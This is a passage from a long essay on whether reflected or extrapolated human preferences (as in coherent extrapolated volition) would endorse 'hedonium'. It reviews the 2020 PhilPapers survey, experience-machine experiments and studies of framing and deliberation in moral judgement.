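| 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 80% | 53% | 33% |
| 90% | 50% | 50% |

When the experience is very persuasive, a person's conversion gives us almost no evidence. In the middle row, a woman who leaves the machine, thanks everyone and returns to her pupils gives us much stronger evidence than one who begs to go back in.

Shemmer describes a similar problem with a religious conversion. Your fully informed self converts, which the information permits but doesn't require, and wants you to convert too. From your standpoint, it may be unreasonable to follow. Shemmer suggests that advice is an imposition unless it is at least acceptable in principle, meaning that somebody you have good reason to trust could see the justification for it.

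In Crisp's second version of the oyster case, the angel offers to alter your desires so that you would want the oyster's pleasures far more strongly than Haydn's, both now and throughout your life in the shell. Crisp thinks the hedonist has to accept that the oyster's life would then be better for you. But the hedonist needn't say that it is better for you with your current desires, because the angel would change what you want without giving you a justification for wanting it or telling you anything new about oysters.

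The violin teacher has learned something if her preference changed because she discovered what the bliss is like, and if she judges that discovery by standards she already accepted or has since revised for good reason. She has been captured if the hour changed her preference or standards directly, and would have done so whatever the bliss was like. A reader's comment on Gwern's outline quotes David Enoch's comparison with a watch, whose battery is worth charging because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If whatever the violin teacher ended up wanting were automatically right, there would be no reason to inform her or protect her from capture.

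An AI could check for capture by waiting until the bliss had worn off and asking her again, but addicts can crave a drug long after they last took it, so waiting isn't enough. It could also give other people the same hour of bliss while they thought about something arbitrary, such as paperclips. If they came out devoted to paperclips, the bliss would be making people value whatever they had been thinking about, just as the laser made rats prefer whichever reward the researchers had paired with it.

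The AI could also ask what else the violin teacher had learned. Someone who has come to know a new kind of pleasure should be able to tell it from similar ones, predict which changes would spoil it, and say which of her old fears about it were wrong. She should still be able to explain what a concert offers that bliss doesn't, even if she now thinks it matters less. If she now prefers bliss but can't remember why she loved music, she has lost some of the information she needed to compare them.

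Shemmer's condition is harder to apply, because if the bliss teaches something that can't be put into words, an honest convert can't explain it to a friend who hasn't felt it. The friend can still ask whether the convert's judgement about everything else has stayed sound. If it has, and the convert passes the other checks, the AI should count her new preference, even though that preference would have appalled her an hour before.

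## What do philosophers' views show about where reflection leads?

Many professional philosophers have spent decades thinking about questions like what makes a life good. They are an imperfect sample of people who have reflected for a long time, since none of them has thought about hedonium for a thousand years or felt the bliss it might contain. But if careful thought tended to make people give up every value except pleasure, we would expect to find many hedonists among them.

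### The 2020 survey

For *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers put 100 questions to philosophers in October and November 2020. They invited 6,112 regular faculty members in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the UK and the US, and 1,573 philosophers who worked elsewhere but published in English. Of these 7,685 people, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey.

One question asked them to choose between "hedonism/experientialism, desire satisfaction, or objective list" as a theory of well-being. 967 philosophers gave a view, and another 184 skipped the question or said they didn't know the subject well enough. PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, a page on the survey's website, reports everyone who accepted or leaned towards a theory separately from those who chose only that theory.

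| Theory of well-being | Endorsed it | Endorsed only it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objective list | 53.2% | 49.9% |
| Desire satisfaction | 18.6% | 15.1% |
| Hedonism or experientialism | 12.7% | 10.1% |
| Other views | 20.1% | |

The middle column adds up to 104.6% because philosophers could endorse more than one theory. Of the 123 who endorsed hedonism or experientialism, 25 also endorsed something else. Some of those 25 may have been undecided. Others may think a good life needs both pleasure and something else, in which case they aren't hedonists in the sense that matters for hedonium.

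The result also depends on which theories were offered. *Can I Get A Little Less Life Satisfaction, Please?* (Plant, 2023) notes that philosophers have used the same three-way division since Parfit set it out in 1984, and that some think it omits a plausible fourth theory, on which a life goes well if the person is satisfied with it. This theory is popular outside philosophy, but anyone who held it had to choose "other" or the closest theory listed.

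The survey also asked philosophers whether they would enter the experience machine. Of the 1,642 who answered, 13.3% said they would and 76.9% said they wouldn't. The 13.3% is very close to the share who endorsed hedonism, but the two groups needn't be the same people. A hedonist might refuse because her children would miss her, and a desire theorist might enter because he wants pleasure most.

The 23% response rate leaves plenty of room for error, but it is hard to believe that most of the philosophers invited favour hedonism. If the answers on well-being are typical of everyone who took the survey, about 61% of those who didn't respond would have to favour hedonism for it to be the majority view, nearly five times the rate among respondents.

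Most of the 967 were also volunteers, because well-being was one of 60 additional questions and each philosopher had to answer only ten of them, chosen at random. But volunteering seems to have made little difference. Hedonism got 11.0% among those who had to answer and 10.7% overall, counting people who skipped the question or didn't know the subject.

### Do ethicists think differently?

The most common specialisms among respondents were epistemology and metaphysics, followed by normative ethics and the philosophy of mind. A hedonist could fairly question the relevance of metaphysicians' views on well-being. Specialists in ethics have probably considered the arguments more carefully, so if reflection favours hedonism, we would expect them to favour it more than their colleagues do.

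There is no sign in the survey that ethicists' views on well-being differ from those of other philosophers. Its tables of the strongest correlations between specialisms and answers don't link any branch of ethics with any theory of well-being, though they include correlations as weak as 0.13, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Ethicists may still be slightly more or less hedonistic than other philosophers, but a big difference would probably have shown up in the tables.

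Specialists in normative ethics did differ a little on some other questions. For example, 48.7% of them leaned towards vegetarianism or veganism, compared with 44.9% of all respondents. They were also slightly more likely to think that life has an objective meaning.

Even a large difference would be hard to interpret. Among specialists in the philosophy of religion who took a side, 78% were theists, compared with 17% of other philosophers. The arguments for God may have persuaded them, but it seems more likely that religious people are drawn to the subject. Similarly, if most specialists in well-being turned out to be hedonists, we would have to ask whether they became hedonists by studying well-being or studied it because they were already hedonists.

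### Which views go together?

Philosophers who accepted an objective-list theory also tended to think that the meaning of life is objective (a correlation of 0.46) and that aesthetic value is objective (0.38). They were less likely to accept a Humean view of practical reason (−0.40), on which all reasons for action depend on what the person desires. This makes sense, because someone who thinks friendship is good for people whether or not they want it will have trouble accepting that all reasons depend on desire.

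So the 53.2% may partly reflect a general belief in objective value rather than 514 independent conclusions about friendship and knowledge. If philosophers gave up that belief, objective list theory would probably lose support. Desire theory seems most likely to gain it, since it suits people who think value depends on what people want. Hedonism wouldn't necessarily gain much, because Sidgwick's version also holds that reason recommends something regardless of what we desire.

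Philosophers who worked in the US were also less likely to be hedonists, with a correlation of −0.14. This is weak, but the value of pleasure presumably doesn't vary by country, so the results of careful reflection shouldn't depend on where a philosopher works.

### Philosophers who answered twice

Some of the 2020 respondents had also taken the first PhilPapers survey in 2009, so we can see whether they changed their minds after eleven more years of thought. The questions about well-being and the experience machine were new in 2020, so we can't compare answers to those. The closest question in both surveys was about normative ethics. Its options were consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes; deontology, which emphasizes duties and rights; and virtue ethics, which emphasizes good character.

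| View | 2009 | 2020 | Change in points | Swing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consequentialism | 29.4% | 23.7% | −5.7 | −4.0 |
| Deontology | 22.8% | 20.8% | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Virtue ethics | 16.0% | 18.7% | +2.7 | +4.4 |

The last column shows the swing, which is the change in a view's relative strength. PhilPapers defines that strength as the view's share minus the average share of all the views on offer. The three views lost an average of about 1.7 points, partly because the 2020 survey made it easier to give a mixed answer. Consequentialism fell by 5.7 points, 4.0 more than the average, while virtue ethics rose.

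This bears only indirectly on hedonism. Consequentialists agree that we should produce good outcomes, but they can disagree about which outcomes are good. G. E. Moore, for example, was a consequentialist who thought that love and the enjoyment of beauty were far better than pleasure alone. Someone else could believe that pleasure is the only thing good for people and also that we must never push anyone off a bridge to produce more of it. So the philosophers who abandoned consequentialism may not have changed their views about pleasure.

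The change is still evidence against the expectation that reflection would lead people to want a universe of hedonium. The usual argument for wanting one depends on both hedonism and the idea that we should produce as much good as possible, and philosophers who reconsidered the second idea moved away from it on balance. But the shift was small and occurred within one group of people. Across comparable departments, which also include younger philosophers, the swing against consequentialism was only 0.5 points.

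On most questions, the swing among people who answered twice was less than two points. This could mean that they had finished reflecting and were satisfied with the results, or that philosophers form their main opinions as students and spend their careers defending them. In the second case, a long career would add much less reflection than it seems to.

Comparing philosophers by age is another rough check. If decades of thought turned philosophers into hedonists, older philosophers should be noticeably more hedonistic than younger ones. But no theory of well-being appears among the survey's strongest correlations with year of birth. A generational difference could be hiding the effect, if philosophers who trained in the 1970s started out less hedonistic than those who trained in the 2000s.

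### From happiness to preferences to lists

Philosophers surveyed in another century might have favoured a different theory. Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher L. W. Sumner, write in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* that Jeremy Bentham made happiness central to the study of well-being in the eighteenth century, and that his influence lasted well into the twentieth.

Economists then turned to preferences. At first, they used preference satisfaction as a stand-in for happiness and didn't think it was good in itself. They still cared about happiness but believed nobody could measure it, whereas anyone can observe what people choose. Over the following decades, people forgot this and began to treat the satisfaction of preferences as well-being itself. Philosophers came to a similar view, although they were more interested in idealized preferences than in actual ones.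 Robert Nozick's experience machine, published in 1974, further damaged hedonism's reputation, and by 2000 preference theories were dominant.

Desire theories have since run into problems of their own. A thirsty man who mistakes a glass of liquid soap for lemonade wants to drink it, but drinking it won't do him any good. Few if any philosophers now accept the simple view that getting what you want always makes your life better. Some count only the desires that a fully informed person would have. Others, such as Amartya Sen, prefer objective theories. Meanwhile, psychologists have found ways to measure happiness after all, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes renewed philosophical interest in happiness as a state of mind. This interest is in what happiness is, and it doesn't amount to a revival of hedonism.

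So the leading theory has changed at least once, and probably twice if we trust the 2020 survey. Nobody polled philosophers about well-being in 2000, though, and the earlier dominance of preference theories owed a lot to economists. Opinion may still be changing, and a hedonist might hope that hedonism will lead again.

Some of these changes look more like progress than others. The case of the liquid soap is a good reason to reject a simple desire theory, and idealized people would presumably remember it. But economists' inability to measure happiness in 1930 was no reason to think that happiness mattered less. If reflection includes shifts like the economists', its outcome could depend on what researchers happened to be able to measure.

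Knowing the arguments well does not guarantee agreement either. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* has four authors, and they disagree about Nozick's experience machine argument. Leiter thinks it works, Bronsteen and Masur reject it, and Tobia is ambivalent because of recent experiments.

### Who becomes a philosopher?

Philosophers aren't a random sample of reflective people, because they chose the field and departments chose them. People who value understanding for its own sake are especially likely to go into philosophy. Those who value it only for the pleasure it brings may see easier ways to enjoy themselves or more effective ways to make others happy. We should therefore expect philosophers to value knowledge more than most people do, which would make objective list theories look more popular than they would be among equally reflective people in general.

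James Andow, a philosopher who has studied how personality relates to views about philosophy, traces research on the wider subject back to William James. If temperament influences what philosophers believe, a group with a different mix of temperaments might reflect just as carefully and reach different conclusions. CEV is supposed to extrapolate everyone's preferences, including those of people with no interest in reading moral philosophy.

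Philosophers also have similar training. About 80% of the respondents described their tradition as analytic, more than half worked in the US, and only about a fifth of those who gave their gender were women. The survey included no questions drawn from non-Western traditions. Many respondents probably first learned about hedonism in an introductory course that soon presented the experience machine as the reason to reject it.

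Shared training means that 967 answers are worth much less than 967 independent opinions. If *n* people's answers have an average correlation of *r* with each other, they tell us about as much as this many independent answers:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If philosophers' common education gives their answers a correlation of only 0.1, then 967 answers provide about as much evidence as ten independent ones (967 / 97.6 ≈ 9.9). The real correlation is unknown and could be lower. But even with a modest shared influence, surveying more philosophers with the same education would soon add little evidence about where reflection leads people in general.

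Errors that philosophers share could also last a long time. *Reasons for Concern* (2019), a paper about ideological bias in philosophy, points out that scientists can usually test their claims by experiment, while claims in ethics often allow no straightforward check. If most philosophers are wrong about pleasure, it isn't clear how anyone would find out.

### Are experts less biased?

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman ran two studies to test whether training in philosophy protects people from ordinary mistakes of judgement. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), they gave moral puzzles to professional philosophers and to other people, and varied the order. The order influenced the philosophers' judgements about as much as everyone else's. It also influenced which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards, which is worse, because philosophers are supposed to use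 principles to correct their reactions to particular cases.

The second study, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), tested whether thinking harder would help. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case, but this didn't reduce the bias. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or already had a stable opinion about it, were no less biased.

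The 2020 survey found the same kind of effect. Philosophers answered one question about whether to switch a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one person instead of five, and another about whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley. Among those who took a side, 89.2% or 77.5% would switch the trolley, depending on which question came first.

If the order of two questions can move philosophers' opinions by nearly 12 points, those opinions are hard to treat as the settled results of reflection. An AI that extrapolated a philosopher's views would also have to choose the order in which to present the arguments. The philosopher might reach a different conclusion if they heard about the experience machine before Sidgwick's case for hedonism rather than after it.

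But the trolley cases may be unusually sensitive. Bourget and Chalmers checked every pair of questions in their survey and found only one other pair with an effect that strong, on a subject unrelated to well-being. A bias of 12 points also wouldn't change the main result. Adding all 12 points to hedonism would bring its share to about 25%, still far behind the objective list even if the list lost 12 points.

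An hour in an experiment is also very different from the fifty years of growing up that Yudkowsky had in mind. Idealized people could know about order effects and read the arguments in every order. The studies show that expertise and a short delay don't remove these biases, which is a good reason to distrust the survey as a guide to idealized preferences, but they don't show that the biases can't be removed.

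### What the survey didn't ask

We don't know how many of the 123 respondents (12.7%) who endorsed "hedonism/experientialism" are hedonists, and some of them may oppose hedonium. Experientialism is the broader view that only what enters your experience can make your life better or worse. An experientialist could think that understanding a proof or being absorbed in a novel is an experience that is good for you apart from how pleasant it is. A universe of simple bliss would lack nearly all the experiences this person values.

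The objective list answer also covers a wide range of views, because the survey didn't ask how much weight people give to the pleasure on the list. One philosopher who chose this answer might think pleasure is a minor good compared with wisdom, while another might think it accounts for nine-tenths of a good life and be happy for someone to fill an unused galaxy with it.

The survey also asked about well-being, which Heathwood treats as a question about what benefits or harms a person. Wanting hedonium everywhere requires the further belief that new pleasure is always worth creating. Consequentialism, which 30.6% of respondents endorsed, can serve as a rough substitute for that belief. If it were unrelated to hedonism, which 12.7% endorsed, about 4% of philosophers would hold both views (0.127 × 0.306). Hedonists are probably more likely than other philosophers to be consequentialists, so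 the real overlap may well be larger, but it can't exceed 12.7%. Some consequentialists don't believe that new pleasure is always worth creating, so even some philosophers in the overlap wouldn't want hedonium.

Many philosophers would also need convincing that hedonium could feel anything. In 2020, 39.2% thought that some future AI systems would be conscious, while 26.8% rejected this. Only 24.2% thought that any worms are conscious, and some versions of hedonium might have simpler minds than a worm's. These are partly factual questions, so full information could greatly change philosophers' answers without changing their values.

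The experience machine question comes closer to measuring a preference than the well-being question does, because it asks what the person would do. A clear majority were against entering the machine. But the machine, like Greg Stock's discovery pill, would replace part of the life a person already has, and hedonium in a remote galaxy wouldn't.

### Would more reflection bring philosophers together?

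Bourget and Chalmers say that philosophers' opinions might be some guide to the truth if philosophy tends to converge on it. But they think it is unclear whether philosophy does converge, so they don't claim that their survey results are such a guide.

CEV needs people's wishes to converge, though not necessarily on a truth. The survey results also give reason to doubt that they would. When asked whether two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, 70.2% of the philosophers who answered said yes and 19.4% said no. If the majority is right, a hedonist and a lover of poetry might keep their original views even with full information, without either making a mistake.

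A hedonist can object that philosophers have human brains and only a few decades to think, and that none of them has felt what hedonium would feel. Perhaps a thousand years of reflection would turn them all into hedonists, but that would be a large change of opinion, and decades of professional reflection don't seem to have started it. Singer moved from preference utilitarianism to hedonism late in his career, but the survey gives no reason to think that many others are following him.

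The survey supports hedonism's opponents less than the 53.2% suggests. Objective-list theorists agree that pleasure isn't the only thing good for people, but they may disagree about what else is on the list and how to weigh it. One might want a universe of scholars and another a universe of families, and neither future would have majority support. Under Yudkowsky's 2004 rules, they could probably still together block hedonists from converting everything into hedonium, because people who want different futures can all object to the same one.

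## What do people choose when offered pleasure without reality?

Researchers have asked students and members of the public, as well as philosophers, to choose between pleasure and reality in experiments based on Robert Nozick's experience machine. The machine, which Nozick introduced in 1974, stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you are actually floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. In his 1989 version, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, you enter for the rest of your life and forget that you chose to. Friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and everyone else can have one too, so nobody needs you to stay behind.

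Nozick expected most people to refuse pleasure without reality. If pleasure were the only thing good for them, refusing would be a mistake, so their refusal seems to be evidence that something else matters, presumably contact with reality.

Someone might refuse the experience machine because she hates being deceived, and still have no objection to hedonium in an empty galaxy. A woman in the machine can falsely believe she has written a novel, but a hedonium mind has no such beliefs. It has no life story, and it may be too simple to be a person.

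Someone could also accept Nozick's experience machine but find hedonium pointless. Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, points out that the machine offers far more than pleasure, perhaps including the chance to pursue beauty or philosophy. A person could accept it for the adventures. So we can't learn much about hedonium from how many people refuse the machine unless we also know why they refuse.

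### Learning that you are already inside

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's 1974 case to 79 first-year students in marketing and philosophy classes, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. Many gave reasons that had little to do with valuing reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused rejected part of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine would break. Another 9% said that coming out every two years, as the 1974 version requires, would be depressing, which is a reason a hedonist could also have for refusing.

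People may also refuse because they don't want to leave the life they have, whether or not it is real. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the offer. In his story, reprinted in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure* (Buscicchi 2021), a man tells you that your brain was put in an experience machine by mistake and has been there all along. You can stay and forget the conversation, or return to your real life.

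De Brigard gave groups of about 24 students different descriptions of their real life outside the machine. Among students told they were really in a maximum-security prison, 87% chose to stay in the machine. Among those told they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, 50% chose to stay. Among those told only that their real life was nothing like the life they knew, 59% chose to stay.

The prison result proves little, since many people who value reality would still want to avoid prison. The Monaco result is more interesting, because half the students turned down a real life that sounds delightful. But with only 24 students, the share in a larger group could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

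Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that De Brigard only moved the problem. If people favour whatever they already have, Nozick's case is unfair to the machine and De Brigard's is unfair to reality. We can get a rough figure by putting the two together. Suppose that being the current option adds *s* points to an option's support, and that reality would get *r*% if neither option had this advantage. Reality got 84% in Nozick's case and 41% when Mr. Smith said only that it was different, so:

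*r* + *s* = 84 and *r* − *s* = 41

This gives *r* = 62.5 and *s* = 21.5. On these figures, a modest majority prefers reality for its own sake, and attachment to the present accounts for the rest. The calculation is crude because the students were different and the two machines didn't promise the same amount of pleasure.

*Reality Doesn't Matter*, a later chapter by De Brigard (2025), adds risk aversion as an explanation for refusing. If people refuse partly because they fear a mistake they can't undo, they have a similar reason to be wary of hedonium. An idealized person who knew exactly what would happen might lose that fear.

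### Choosing for Boris

Weijers tried to write a case that favoured neither reality nor an experience machine. A stranger called Boris has spent half his life in each, without noticing the switches, and had nearly all of his best experiences in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and he won't remember choosing. Weijers asked about 80 students to ignore the effects on anyone else and say which would be best for Boris, and 54.5% chose the machine.

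In a set of slides, Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, breaks down the rise from Nozick's 16% into three steps.

| Change to the case | Rise in support for the machine |
| --- | --- |
| Removing irrelevant worries | 16 points |
| Choosing for a stranger instead of yourself | 12 points |
| Making the stranger equally used to both lives | 12 points |

An earlier round in 2011, with slightly different wording, also found a gap of about 12 points for the last step. In that round, 60% of 124 students chose the machine for Boris after reading that people in it really made their own decisions. In the later round, they read that people in the machine only felt as if they did. The loss of real choice may have put a few people off, but the drop is too small to be sure.

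The 54.5% who chose the machine are strong evidence that the 84% for reality depended heavily on how Nozick set up the choice, though a sample of about 80 students is too small to firmly establish that a majority favors the machine.

The 12-point difference when choosing on a stranger's behalf matters most for hedonium. Weijers suggested that people are more rational about lives that aren't their own, though they may also just be less protective of a stranger's contact with reality. Either way, a decision about hedonium is a decision about strangers, so answers about Boris are probably a better guide to it than answers about oneself. But Boris's machine offers much more than simple bliss, including what feels like striving for goals, and even grief. The students who recommended it chose a richer and more enjoyable life for Boris, and we don't know how many would have recommended a warm glow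 and nothing else.

### How much is reality worth?

Boris's machine was also much more enjoyable than his real life. Rowland suspected that many of the people who chose it value reality, but value a great deal of extra pleasure more. Rowland therefore gave 81 people recruited online a version in which both lives were equally happy, and 73 (90%) chose reality. Seven of the eight who chose the machine gave explanations suggesting that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more fun.

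Rowland didn't give participants the option of saying that the two lives were equally good, which is what a convinced hedonist ought to say. Only one of the 73 mentioned wanting that option, so its absence probably didn't distort the result much.

Buscicchi raises a better objection, which he takes from Weijers and calls the freebie problem. Even if you are 95% sure that only pleasure matters, you should still choose reality in Rowland's version, because Boris gives up nothing for it and there is a 5% chance that it is worth having. You would also choose a house with free health insurance over the same house without it, but that choice wouldn't show whether you valued the insurance at a thousand dollars or ten cents. To find out, someone would have to offer you a choice between the house with insurance and a bigger house without it.

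Rowland's and Weijers's results are consistent. Rowland's suggests that nearly everyone values reality to some degree, and Weijers's suggests that about half of his students would give it up on Boris's behalf in exchange for much more pleasure.

### Staying for other people

People may be more reluctant to leave their friends and families than to leave reality itself. The experiments so far mostly can't separate these two motives, because entering Nozick's machine and leaving De Brigard's both mean losing everyone you know.

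In his 2018 slides, Weijers reports an attempt to separate them. He offered 140 American adults a permanent place in a machine that would simulate enhanced versions of their favourite people, and 42% said they should accept. He asked another 101 people to suppose that all their friends and relatives had already gone into machines of their own and could never be seen again either way. In that group, 68% said they should accept.

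A 26-point rise is large, and it is hard to explain as a preference for reality, since reality was equally real in both versions and only lonelier in one. About a third still wanted to stay in reality, perhaps because they valued it for itself or hoped to make new friends.

In a later talk, *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) asks whether wanting to keep our relationships is a bias. He imagines that every other human has vanished, and that you can either stay among familiar places or enter a machine that continues your old relationships, with equal pleasure either way. Weijers expects most people to choose the machine, though he had not surveyed anyone. If he is right, many people would prefer an imitation of their friends to a real world without them.

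Neither answer does much to support the case for hedonium. A person who refuses the machine because she loves her brother has a reason to keep the Earth as it is. Her love gives her no reason to object to hedonium in a distant galaxy, but it also gives her no reason to want it there, because hedonium wouldn't contain even an imitation of him.

Among the 140, people who had felt depressed more often in the past week were also more likely to accept the machine, as were those more interested in virtual reality. Weijers had tested many traits and warned that he hadn't yet corrected for this, so some of these links may be due to chance. The link with depression is easy to believe, though, because someone who is miserable may want relief more than she wants pleasure without reality. An AI that extrapolated her preferences would have to work out what she would choose if she were well.

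### A pill instead of a tank

In a 2018 study that Buscicchi describes, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared people's willingness to get pleasure from a machine and from a pill. In a short version of Nozick's thought experiment, 29% said they would enter the machine. When the machine was offered as an escape from a future of almost entirely unpleasant experiences, 26% said they would enter it. But 53% said they would take a daily pill that made their experiences almost exclusively pleasurable for the rest of their lives, without harming their health.

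The pill leaves people in the real world with their real friends, so the rise from 29% to 53% suggests that many who refuse the machine want more pleasure but won't leave their real lives to get it. The pill also sounds more ordinary than a tank, which may explain part of the difference.

Buscicchi thinks the pill raises a different question because it stops people's feelings from matching what happens to them, though it doesn't remove them from reality. Someone on the pill would presumably feel good even at his mother's funeral. This mismatch could be why 47% still said no, and it resembles Yudkowsky's reason for refusing the discovery pill.

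This objection may not apply to hedonium, which would have no mother and so couldn't have the wrong feelings about her funeral. But people's acceptance of the pill doesn't clearly support hedonium either, since they may have been attracted by pleasure added to a life that already had everything else.

### Do philosophers follow the instructions better?

Most philosophers in the PhilPapers survey would stay out of the machine, and defenders of Nozick's argument can reply that trained philosophers know how to set irrelevant worries aside. Guido Löhr tested this in 2018 by giving several versions of the case to philosophers and to other people. The philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent across versions. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers (including one who wrote "Gf would be sad") and 39% of the others gave reasons that ignored the instructions or added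 to the story.

Löhr's results reflect badly on the philosophers if the thought experiment is a test of hedonism. Nozick's question is about what is good for *you*, so your girlfriend's feelings are irrelevant. But an AI that followed idealized preferences would need to know what people want, and not wanting to make your girlfriend sad is a legitimate preference. As these experiments get better at isolating well-being, they leave out more of people's actual reasons. Weijers told his participants to ignore their families and asked what was best for Boris, or for themselves, so someone could answer "the machine" and still be unwilling to enter it.

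### Does thinking longer favour hedonism?

Nobody in these experiments had long to think. If deliberation tended to turn people into hedonists, their first answers would understate how many would want hedonium on reflection. But the best-known experiments on deliberation and moral judgement ask about harming one person to save several others, not about pleasure, and they count willingness to do the harm as the utilitarian answer.

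Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, had some people solve three trick problems before answering moral dilemmas and others after. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The problems were meant to make people distrust their first thoughts. People who solved them first gave more utilitarian answers to the dilemmas, and so did people who were more reflective to begin with.

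In a second experiment, participants read about a brother and sister who have consensual sex, along with either a strong or a weak argument that they did nothing wrong. The strong argument was more persuasive than the weak one, but only when participants had extra time to think before answering. This is encouraging for those who hope that reflection improves judgement, but it also means that the effect of extra time depends on the quality of the argument. More time would make hedonism more persuasive if Sidgwick's arguments are good, and could make it less persuasive if Moore's replies are better.

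Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Intuitive Greater Good*, asked people for two answers to each dilemma. People had to give the first quickly while holding a pattern in memory, which left little capacity for careful thought. They could take as long as they liked over the second. Across four studies, when the final answer was utilitarian, the first had been utilitarian too in more than 70% of cases.

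The two sets of results are compatible. A reflective mood may move some people towards utilitarian answers, while most who give those answers favoured them from the start. But if deliberation changes so few minds about trolley problems, we shouldn't assume it would lead most people to endorse something as strange as hedonium.

Even a large shift wouldn't show that they had become hedonists. A man might push someone off a bridge to save five people because he wants all five to see their children again.

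People also remain sensitive to wording after they deliberate. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, gave philosophers a version of a well-known disease puzzle in which the same outcomes can be described as lives saved or as deaths. The wording had a large effect on the philosophers' answers. We could just as easily describe making hedonium as waking dead matter into joy or as using up a galaxy that could have held a thousand civilizations.

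### A future of pure pleasure

*Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, a post on a rationalist forum, brings the thought experiment closer to hedonium by removing the simulated life. Its machine gives you "maximal, beyond-orgasmic pleasure" for the rest of an abnormally long life, but the choice still concerns your own life.

Inglis asked people at a Chinese university about a "universal pure pleasure machine", which would give every sentient being a constant high, something like heroin's, without any virtual world. Only 5.3% said this was "a good future that we should desire to achieve".

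This is much lower support than any version of the experience machine received. If deception were people's main objection to Nozick's machine, a machine that deceives nobody should have been more popular. But removing the illusion also removed the travel, the novels and the friends, which may have been most of the attraction. Inglis removed the virtual world and connected everyone at the same time, so we can't tell which change people disliked.

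The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests other reasons to be careful. A plan for everyone may provoke moral objections that a private choice wouldn't. People may also have pictured the machine as boring, though by design it can't be, or found the idea of a permanent drug high disgusting. An idealized person might get over the disgust, or at least know whether it was a good reason to refuse.

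The 5.3% is best read as a first reaction to full endorsement, since nobody is left outside in Inglis's future. A person who said no might still be happy for one galaxy to be set aside for hedonium, but they couldn't express that in their answer. The question also didn't cover creating new minds, because everyone in the scenario already exists and has a life to lose.

Inglis's study seems to be the closest thing to a poll on hedonium. There doesn't appear to be a good survey of the general public on whether some or all of the universe should be filled with simple bliss.

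### What a better study would ask

Most of the evidence comes from students in a few countries and from Americans who answer surveys online. They spent only minutes on the question, and most were thinking about a single life, usually their own. Opinion could also shift as virtual reality becomes more familiar, so even a perfect survey today might be out of date in twenty years.

A more useful study would ask people about a galaxy that nobody will ever visit. Researchers could separately vary the things that Inglis combined. Some participants would choose between hedonium and an empty galaxy, others between hedonium and a happy civilization. Some would read about simple bliss, others about minds with rich and happy imaginary lives. Everyone would then say whether they wanted hedonium, whether they would give anything up to get it, and whether they would try to stop it. Someone who says she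 wants hedonium but wouldn't pay a dollar for it is closer to passive endorsement than to partial endorsement.

The participants should then spend six months in groups discussing the best arguments on each side. Half would read the case for hedonism first and half the case against. A third group would meet for just as long but discuss something else, to show how much opinions drift on their own. A year later, the researchers would ask everyone again, with the options reworded.

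Suppose 5% of each group wanted hedonium at the start, and six months later 20% of those who first read the case for it did, compared with 8% of those who first read the case against it. With 300 people in each group, this 12-point gap would be more than four times its standard error, so it would be very unlikely to be due to chance. If each group had only 24 people, as in De Brigard's study, the gap would be little more than one standard error, and the researchers could conclude almost nothing.

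If the gap closed over the following year, that would be some evidence that people reach the same view on reflection, whatever they read first. If it didn't, there would be a case for treating either the 20% or the 8% as what people want on reflection, and neither group would have felt the bliss they were judging.

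## Does the answer depend on how, and whose, preferences are extrapolated?

If two groups read the same arguments about hedonium in opposite orders and still disagreed a year later, each group's view would have a claim to be what people want on reflection. An AI acting on idealized preferences would need a reason to follow one group over the other, and it isn't obvious that there is one.

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a post on a rationalist forum, denies that anybody "really" wants anything in the sense that extrapolation requires. Its example is a hunter-gatherer who wants to kill a lot of animals and become chief. If he had grown up elsewhere, he might have been a vegetarian mathematician who cared mostly about abstract puzzles. A reader replied that a question is harder when its answer depends on many circumstances, but that there is still a fact about each case.

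The reply seems right. "How long does it take to get to Madrid?" has a definite answer once you say where you are starting and how you are travelling. Similarly, there may be one fact about what the hunter would think of hedonium after a thousand years of discussion with other hunters, and a different fact about what he would think after a thousand years alone with Sidgwick's books. Somebody still has to decide which of these facts the AI should act on.

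### Choosing a procedure

Full information is the most natural starting point for extrapolating a person's preferences because it removes factual ignorance. But a fully informed person may still have conflicting intuitions, and facts alone don't determine how she should resolve them. For example, she has to decide how much weight to give a moral theory's simplicity relative to its fit with her intuitions about particular cases.

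Suppose someone gives hedonism 9 out of 10 for simplicity and 3 for fit, and a list of many goods 3 for simplicity and 8 for fit. If simplicity has weight *w* and fit has weight 1 − *w*, hedonism scores 3 + 6*w* and the list scores 8 − 5*w*, so hedonism wins when *w* is above 5/11, or about 45%. With these scores, a physicist who gives simplicity half the weight becomes a hedonist, while a novelist who gives it a quarter doesn't. Favoring simpler theories has worked well in physics, but it can't have helped anyone find independent moral truths if there are none.

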